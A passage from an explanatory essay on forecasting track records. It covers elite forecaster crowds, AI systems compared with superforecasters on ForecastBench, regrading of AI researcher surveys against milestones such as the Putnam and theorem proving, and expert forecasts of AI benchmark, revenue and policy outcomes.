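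Credentials are a poor substitute for a track record when judging forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that accuracy among the 515 forecasters had practically no correlation with holding an advanced degree (0.01) or with how expert people considered themselves (0.00). The correlation was only slightly higher for scores on a test of political knowledge (0.10), and reached 0.27 for intelligence tests. Fame may even be a bad sign. They also cite an earlier study by Tetlock, in which political experts who were more in demand with governments, businesses and the media tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

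### Small crowds of past winners

If past scores partly reflect skill, a crowd of people with good records should beat a larger crowd of everybody. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, tested this on 136 new questions in the tournament's fourth season. The elite forecasters had qualified by finishing in the top 2% of their group in one of the first three seasons. Some forecasters stated probabilities in teams, and others traded alone in a play-money market. The scores are for each crowd's combined forecast, on the 0-to-2 scale.

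| Method | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Teams | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

The elite crowds were more accurate even though they were less than a third of the size of the ordinary ones. The simple average of just two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, was better than that of all the ordinary teams combined. When they worked in teams, the two kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, and the elite ones did better because they were better at telling which events would happen. In the markets, elite traders worked alone and still had a 20% advantage, so teamwork can't fully explain the superforecasters' success.

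Some of that advantage may come from experience rather than talent. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, while every superforecaster had competed before. The project had also invited superforecasters to workshops. In the third season, superforecasters who had spent a year in the elite teams scored better than newly promoted ones, either because the year had improved them or because the weaker ones had left.

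Economists show the same pattern. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, describe a panel of about 50 forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*. Sung Won Sohn had the most accurate forecasts for the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. (One fallen winner proves little, of course, and a writer looking for an opening anecdote will choose a winner who fell a long way.)

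They tested this on about 28,000 forecasts from the Philadelphia survey, made between 1969 and 2009, and 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments. They ranked the judges only on earlier performance, then compared the later accuracy of the top-ranked judge, the average of the top few, and the average of everyone. The average of the top three to six judges consistently beat the top-ranked judge and did at least as well as the average of the whole panel.

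The winner's curse helps to explain this. Luck inflates the record of the person in first place the most, and anyone who relies on that person alone gets the full drop in accuracy when the luck doesn't repeat. Picking five people requires only that good records reflect some skill, and the five judges' errors partly cancel. Someone choosing in advance can realistically do better than a random economist by relying on a small group with good records.

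The largest test comes from fantasy football, in which people pick real players and earn points based on their performance. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, used the records of about 2.5 million participants in the English Premier League's game in the 2012/13 season. Participants' experience and past results explained 23% of the variance in their scores that season, a correlation of about 0.48. Each step up of a tenth in the past rankings was worth roughly 25 points on a typical score of about 1,800, and the top tenth gained more than 50.

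They then asked whether they could have found a better crowd beforehand. They fitted their formula for skill to earlier seasons, left out the people whose choices they would use for the test, and treated each choice of a player as a vote. Small crowds picked this way beat the whole crowd. Many people would also have done better by copying someone with a good record.

In each of these studies, a good past record predicted success on new outcomes. But those records were long, covering scores of questions, years of quarterly forecasts or whole football seasons. A forecaster who has answered a dozen questions about AI has a much shorter record. Whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting is a separate question.

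### Ranking machines: ForecastBench

The same difficulties arise when the forecasters are AI systems. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems alongside a group of superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as economic statistics. The other half, called "market questions", come from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms. For these, the organisers give entrants the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own is due.

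In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The p-value for Cassi's overall comparison was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute wrote that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

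Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing steadily improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts from July 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.

Both points are fair. The people and the newer systems answered different questions, so the benchmark compares how far each beat or fell short of the market price. If the markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, the same lead over the price would have been harder to achieve in 2026. The institute acknowledged the age of the baseline and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

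Good Judgment also argued that its forecasters beat the markets on US interest rates, citing two occasions when they had, in 2023 and in September 2025. A company that sells forecasts has an incentive to choose its best examples, and two successes can't show how often its forecasters beat the markets.

In *The Copier Line*, published in August 2026, an analyst writing as Dominus (2026) tested whether anyone on ForecastBench beats the market price. The analysis compared the scores of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with those of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was more recent than the one in the prompts. Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), beat it by a margin that would ordinarily count as statistically significant.

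But testing hundreds of entries produces lucky successes, just as ranking them does. Dominus found that 437 of the 527 were clearly worse than the price, which left 90 that might be equally good. An entry with no real advantage had a 2.5% chance of passing the test, so about two of the 90 should have passed by luck, and two did. Statisticians correct for this multiple-testing problem by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. For one entry to pass alone among 527, it would need a p-value below about 0.0001. By this standard, none of the entries reliably beat the price, and 442 were reliably worse. Even if the correction had covered only the 90 plausible entries, none would have reliably beaten the price, because a lone success would still need a p-value below about 0.0006.

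Dominus nevertheless thinks the two uncorrected results deserve attention, because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, and many of the outcomes behind that ranking were counted again in August, so its p-value still reflects the selection of a top performer. If all 90 plausible entries had been no better than the price and their luck had been independent, at least one would have had a p-value as low as 0.004 about 30% of the time.

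The superforecasters earned their place in earlier tournaments, before anyone wrote these questions, so they were not picked from the leaderboard afterward. Their Brier score was 0.083 on today's scale, against 0.100 for the market. This is another success for a select crowd on new questions, but a modest one, because it rests on 57 questions from a single round.

Copying further complicates the ranking. Dominus calculates that an entrant who simply submitted the market price given in the prompt would score 70.9 on the benchmark's published index, where higher is better. About three quarters of the leaderboard scored no better than that. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the crowd. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters had scored 80.3 in April, and their score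 fell without any change in their forecasts because the index depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool had become harder.

### Picking and grading

Ranking misleads only when the same data both pick the forecasters and grade them. In the contest with 421 entrants, the winner's score of 3.0 is inflated because it includes the luck that put the winner first. On new questions the winner will score 0.6 on average, and that figure needs no correction for the luck in the first win. The fair test of Cassi's system would use the market questions that were still open when the institute singled it out in July.

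The new data must come from different events, because questions that depend on the same events as the old ones will repeat some of the old luck. A second round of selection is also easy to miss. If a magazine follows ten past winners for a year and then profiles the most accurate one, it has used that year's results to choose its subject, and would need another year of forecasts to find out how good that person is.

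## Did surveys of AI researchers predict AI progress as well as reported?

The superforecasters earned their reputation on many questions about the near future. AI researchers usually forecast events years away, so their record grows slowly and a single survey can dominate it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey with four colleagues in 2016. They wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The forecast that drew the most attention was the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody can check that forecast yet. The researchers also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and the predicted dates for most of those have now passed.

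According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each researcher saw four milestones picked at random. Half of them gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each median date therefore comes from only about 22 people's answers. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

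### Nine expected, ten met

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the survey's forecasts with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey called a milestone feasible if a lab could reach it within a year, so Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. The researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten.

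Levermore also tested whether the researchers had predicted dates that were too late or too early overall. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been about 0.26 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer.

Another copy of the article, still online, gives the score as 0.19. Levermore had changed two verdicts two days after publication, after a reader's comments. Beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 went from met to not met. Explaining a machine's moves in any computer game went from not met to met, because Levermore had played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found that it explained its moves well. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the score got worse.

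The arithmetic shows why. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which the researchers had given a date, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. A milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten therefore counted as 10%. The revised verdicts give these totals:

| Chance given | Met | Not met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
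| 50% | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

Dividing the total of 6.80 by 32 gives a score of 0.21. StarCraft had a 50% chance, so it adds 0.25 to the total whether or not AI had managed it. Explaining game moves had a 10% chance, so it adds 0.81 if met and 0.01 if not. One person's opinion of a chatbot at Scrabble changed the verdict on that task from unmet to met. If only that verdict is changed back, the total is 6.00 and the score is 0.19.

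Both scores are better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. A harder baseline to beat uses only the researchers' overall expectation that AI would reach nine of the 32 milestones. Giving every milestone a 28% chance on that basis scores 0.216, practically the same as the 0.2125 for the researchers' separate forecasts. Levermore worried that rounding down had penalised the researchers unfairly, but reading their chances off straight lines between the dates they gave also results in a score of 0.216. The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but knew much less about which ones.

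The researchers knew something about the milestones, because their forecasts scored better than the same forecasts reassigned to milestones at random. Levermore tried one such reassignment, which scored 0.31 (lower is better). That was an unlucky draw, since the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27, but the real forecasts beat that average too. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

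### One essay, several verdicts

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts a few months later by comparing each median date with the year in which AI reached the milestone. By his count, the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. (By the dates in the article's table, they were too early on at least seven, which is a small difference.) Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range, because AI had still not beaten the best humans at Angry Birds. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling" and gave the example of the high-school history essay. The researchers' median date for it was 2023, and he judged that AI had managed it that year.

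Levermore had marked the same milestone as not met. The survey's wording called for an essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and one teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* disputed the verdict, and one sent a ChatGPT essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The essay milestone was the success that most impressed Alexander, but Levermore calculated that counting it as met would have worsened the researchers' original score from 0.19 to 0.21, because the rounded forecast gave it only a 10% chance.

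The forecast of 2023 comes from only the half of the researchers who gave dates. The other half gave a 25% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, which implies a forecast of 2036. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined the two halves and reported 2026. A writer could therefore present the forecast as exactly right, three years late or thirteen years late without misreporting the results.

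The Angry Birds failure is also open to dispute, because the survey's definition concerns what a leading lab could do within a year. Levermore suspected that AI had not beaten the best players mainly because no lab was seriously trying. If so, the forecast may have been right, but a grader who looks only for public achievements could not tell.

The result depended as much on when the forecasts were graded as on who graded them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months before Levermore's cut-off. Of the ten milestones Levermore counted as met, the researchers had given three a 10% chance each, and according to Alexander, ChatGPT was the first system to achieve those three. Without them, seven milestones would have been met against nine expected, and the Brier score would have been 0.14. The researchers would have looked slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress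 and considerably better at predicting which milestones would be met.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same milestones. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. When Alexander graded their forecasts in June 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the new median dates and none had come later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

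AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey began. Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, and Alexander and the other judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The survey's median forecast for that milestone was 2027. By Alexander's dating, AI could also sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python programs by 2021, but the researchers expected both in 2025. Grace's team had kept these questions to match the earlier survey.

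Researchers also did badly on questions about things that had not yet happened. ChatGPT appeared about four months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which researchers had predicted were four, five, five, nine and ten years away. Alexander had wondered whether questions about things that had already happened confused people, but that would not explain these five errors.

The score of nine to nil still exaggerates the failure. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. When Alexander graded the forecasts in mid-2023, no milestone could possibly have been late, and the only available verdicts were "early" and "not yet due". The five that ChatGPT met also amount to one surprise rather than five. (Alexander's tables are not quite consistent either. Two milestones, reconstructing a scene from video and transcribing speech, count as met in the 2016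 comparison but not in the 2022 one. Including them would make it eleven to nil.)

The 2016 tally has a milder version of the same problem. All six milestones that arrived early had a median date of 2026. Another eleven, with dates from 2024 to 2026, were still open in mid-2023 and were not counted. Those eleven could have shifted the balance that impressed Alexander in either direction once they came due.

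A forecast of 2027 for something that happened in 2019 is still an error, most likely because the researchers didn't know it had happened. The survey asked each researcher about a few randomly chosen milestones, and someone who works on medical images has no reason to follow computer poker. An expert in one part of AI may know little more than a layperson about another, which limits how much expertise any single median reflects.

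### A fixed distance into the future

Similar groups of researchers looked far more accurate in 2016 than in 2022. Alexander suggests that this is because many of them chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than forecasting a date. Suppose a researcher thinks a task is hard but not impossible, and says "seven years" whenever anyone asks. If AI manages the task in 2023, the 2016 answer is exactly right and the 2022 answer is six years too late, though neither was based on knowledge of when AI would manage the task.

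The two surveys make it possible to test this. If researchers had real dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed where they were between 2016 and 2022. If they had only a distance in mind, the dates would have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years, halfway between the two. (The mean moved only about one year, because three milestones came forward by 14, 24 and 29 years.)

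The milestones behind that median show two different patterns. The predicted dates for twelve milestones moved five or more years later, close to what would happen if researchers had given the same number of years in both surveys. The dates for another eight moved exactly one year later, and in all eight cases the researchers had said "ten years" in 2016 and "five years" in 2022. A preference for round numbers seems to explain much of this. In the 2022 survey, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. Answers this coarse can't track a technology from one year to the next, and their accuracy depends a good deal on luck.

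Some of the change in forecast dates may have been reasonable. If robots had made less progress with laundry than people hoped in 2016, it was right to predict a later date. Different people also answered the second time, and a median based on 22 answers can shift by several years through chance. But neither explanation accounts for the milestones that AI had already reached.

A third survey shows that the distance isn't fixed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and published the results two years later in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compares the answers with those from a survey fourteen months earlier, in 2022. If the distance were fixed, the predicted dates would have moved a little over a year later. Instead, 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later.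 On average the dates moved 1.0 year earlier, so the expected wait shrank by about two years.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and seems to have changed researchers' minds. But they corrected their forecasts only after its release, and only in part. Of the 18 milestones the JAIR paper compares with the original 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates than in that survey. Among the researchers who gave dates, the typical forecast for publishable theorems hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

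Grace and her colleagues acknowledge signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked", citing the wide disagreement among respondents and the effect of small changes in wording. They argue that AI researchers' guesses are still useful alongside other methods, because researchers know the technology.

### The mathematics milestones in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, ten years after the first survey, 28 of its 32 median forecast dates had passed. The other four were for the milestones the researchers had considered hardest: translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document (2036), writing a bestselling novel or story (2046), matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (2051) and routinely proving publishable theorems (2066). AI has already reached the Putnam milestone and arguably the theorem-proving one.

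The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, with twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. In December 2025 the company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each session began and gave them to its AxiomProver system. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all twelve. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) lists another system that solved all twelve of the same problems and two that solved eleven.

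The best human entrant scored 110 points out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Twelve complete solutions would beat that, but Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* shows that the system had solved only eight problems when the contest ended and needed several more days for the rest. One of the eight took 185 minutes, slightly longer than a session. Under the students' time limit, the system would have ranked below the winner. However, the survey's wording includes no time limit, and its definition of "feasible" allows a lab another year.

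Performance on older problems also improved quickly. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the January 2026 standings on PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past problems. The leading system had solved 668, with a spending limit of $1,400 per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2, from 2025, had solved 86. The fresh contest is the better test because a model may have been trained on published solutions to past problems. By either test, the 2016 median was about 25 years too late, while the 2022 median, 2027, was off by no more than two years.

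The theorem-proving milestone is harder to grade. The survey defines it as AI "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". In June 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. A judge could reasonably have said then that AI was not yet doing this routinely. In October, OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-written solutions to problems from across mathematics (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*), which made it much harder to dispute that AI met the "routinely" condition.

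Two graders working two weeks apart would have had different evidence about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. On 20 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on "a claimed proof". *Math*, from the news feed AIAIAI.FYI, reports that by early December Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude had posted the proof in Lean, so that a computer could check it.

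It is still arguable whether the systems worked "autonomously" and were "generating the theorems", because Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and people had posed both that problem and the ones OpenAI used. A strict judge could therefore mark the milestone as not met. The description in Alexander's table asks only for new theorems of comparable difficulty, so a judge who relied on it would mark the milestone as met. A judge who took "feasible" seriously would probably do the same, since a leading lab could very likely build, within a year, a system that also chooses its own theorems. Either way, 2066 now looks decades too late, and even the 2022 median of 2037 looks about ten years too late.

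A related milestone in the 2023 survey is open to the same dispute. To meet it, AI must solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (which include the Riemann hypothesis), "without more input from humans". The researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
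| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 (Alexander); not by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023, possibly for lack of effort |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | December 2025, or slightly later with a time limit |
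| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, or not yet on a strict reading |

The 2016 researchers did better overall than the 2022 researchers on the first five milestones in the table, but the 2022 researchers did far better on the two from mathematics. Anyone grading the forecasts in 2023 saw only the first pattern. The Putnam result is also the second outcome outside the 2016 researchers' 90% range, this time because AI reached the milestone earlier than they expected. They had given that less than a 10% chance of happening before 2031.

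A fair regrade would cover all 32 milestones. Replacing the history essay with the Putnam as the one example everybody remembers would be a mistake, because both are memorable for being extreme. A minimum count of the milestones reached is twelve, made up of Levermore's ten, the Putnam, and the history essay, which Levermore later thought GPT-4 could write. Including theorems would make it thirteen. AI has probably reached some of the other 19 since February 2023.

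The half of the researchers who gave probabilities expected about 13 milestones to be reached within ten years, and the half who gave dates expected about 18. The first group's total may turn out too low, while the second group's could still be about right. As before, an accurate total would not show the large errors on individual milestones. The first group, for example, put the chance of success within ten years at 90% for Angry Birds and at 5% for each of the two mathematics milestones.

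### What one good survey can establish

In the first six years after the 2016 survey, AI reached about as many milestones as the surveyed researchers had expected. This is evidence against the extreme views that AI researchers hopelessly overhype their field or that they fail to see its progress. It is weaker evidence than 32 separate successes would be, because ChatGPT alone accounted for several of the milestones reached.

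Good results at one grading date don't show why the forecasts were good. By 2023, a researcher who understood the technology could have had much the same record as one who always answered "five to ten years". Only asking the same questions again could distinguish the two, and when Grace's team did so, the answers looked more like habit than understanding. The JAIR results then showed that researchers do revise their views, at least after a shock.

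Success over six years is also weak evidence that forecasts for several decades will be accurate. In 2016 the researchers' median forecasts placed only four milestones more than ten years away. These are the closest available test of their long-range judgment, and selecting them by forecast date avoids choosing examples by how they turned out. AI reached at least one of the four, and arguably two, within about ten years. Four cases are a very small sample, but they give no reason to assume that the researchers' date for HLMI is as accurate as their short-range forecasts.

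The published record on this survey is unusually complete. Levermore listed a verdict for every milestone and published a worse score for the researchers after a reader raised doubts. Alexander included both the praise and the evidence against it in one article. Readers would overestimate the researchers' accuracy only if they quoted the 0.19 score or stopped reading Alexander's article before the second survey.

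## How did forecasters do when AI questions were fixed in advance?

Levermore and Alexander each graded the whole list of milestones from the 2016 survey, so neither was cherry-picking. A few other exercises also avoided cherry-picking, usually with clearer rules. Their organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the outcomes and later graded every question that had resolved. Forecasters in these exercises mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. The main exception was a survey that asked for scores only a year ahead, where the typical forecast was close. Results on other subjects, such as revenue and public opinion, were mixed.

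### Benchmark scores up to three years ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The full report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts among the 169 participants, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute graded all 38.

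Four of the results concern well-known tests of AI. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

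| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters spread their probability over many possible benchmark scores, so the chance they give to any exact score is practically zero. A figure like 9.3% must therefore refer to a range. The institute's summary doesn't define the range, but the natural reading is "a score at least this high". For example, if the best score turned out to be 80%, a figure of 10% would mean that the forecaster had given a 10% chance to a score of 80% or higher.

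On this reading, a well-calibrated forecaster should see results in the top tenth of the expected range one time in ten, in the top half five times in ten, and so on. Over many questions, the probabilities should average about 50%. Both groups' averages were far below that, and none of their eight probabilities reached 50%.

All four outcomes depended on how quickly AI models improved at reasoning, so multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that all four would happen. Multiplication gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If a single surprise explains all four outcomes, the chance could be as high as the lowest of each group's four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts were clearly too cautious, but their four misses count against them less than four independent misses would.

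The averages cover only these four results. The resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, but the summary gives no comparable figures for them.

### Questions that resolve early

Forecasters on the Olympiad question predicted the year AI would win a gold medal, so their answers could be graded this soon only if AI won early.

Even a few questions like this can distort a track record. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 Metaculus users on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had resolved early and had scheduled dates after data collection ended in August 2024. Including them visibly changed the crowd's measured calibration.

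The distortion in XPT is small. Excluding the Olympiad question raises the average probability from 9.7% to 12.2% for the superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30.0% for the experts, but both groups still underestimated AI progress.

Early resolution matters much more for the institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, who answer a new set of questions every month. Most of the deadlines fall between the end of 2026 and 2040, so the evidence so far comes from a few questions that can be checked early because AI has already made enough progress on them.

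One of them concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so a model had reached the score forecast for 2030 before the institute published the forecast. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

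Another question used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so most of the predicted increase had happened in less than three weeks.

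LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also asked 277 experts, in August and September 2025, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040, though a quarter gave it less than 30%. Victoria Bazir, in a news article about the panel, puts the experts' forecast for 2030 at 20%. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, about fourteen months after the survey. Because the question counts substantial help, it avoids the dispute over human input that affects the similar milestone in Grace's survey.

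The programming and METR scores suggest that the experts were too cautious. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But nobody can show that a forecast of a record score was too high until the deadline arrives, so the early checks will consist almost entirely of forecasts that were too low, even if half of LEAP's forecasts turn out to be too high. The programming forecast was still a serious error, since AI did in weeks what the median expert expected to take five years, but these examples can't show how often LEAP's experts make such errors.

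Strict wording can also keep a question open after a similar event has happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. With slightly looser wording, it would have been another early surprise for LEAP's experts.

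### Benchmark scores one year ahead

AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants were not a typical group of experts. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

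During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores on three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
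| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. On every benchmark, the median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" would have been, even if "no change" is measured from the higher scores after o3. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Forecasts of benchmark records depend partly on what companies are expected to publish, and some respondents had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

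The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled when AI Digest combined the two groups. If the survey had closed before o3, it would have badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

Some of the outcomes are also inexact. The RE-Bench score comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare. Epoch AI's analysis first listed the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error.

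Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, and the average was 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. However, only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges, and the several hundred ranges were tested against only five outcomes.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public opinion

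The same forecasters did worse on questions about money. They forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the yearly total implied by the latest rate of sales. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% confidence ranges contained the outcome.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which even people who expected very rapid AI progress didn't foresee.

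They made the opposite error about public opinion. About 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in late 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

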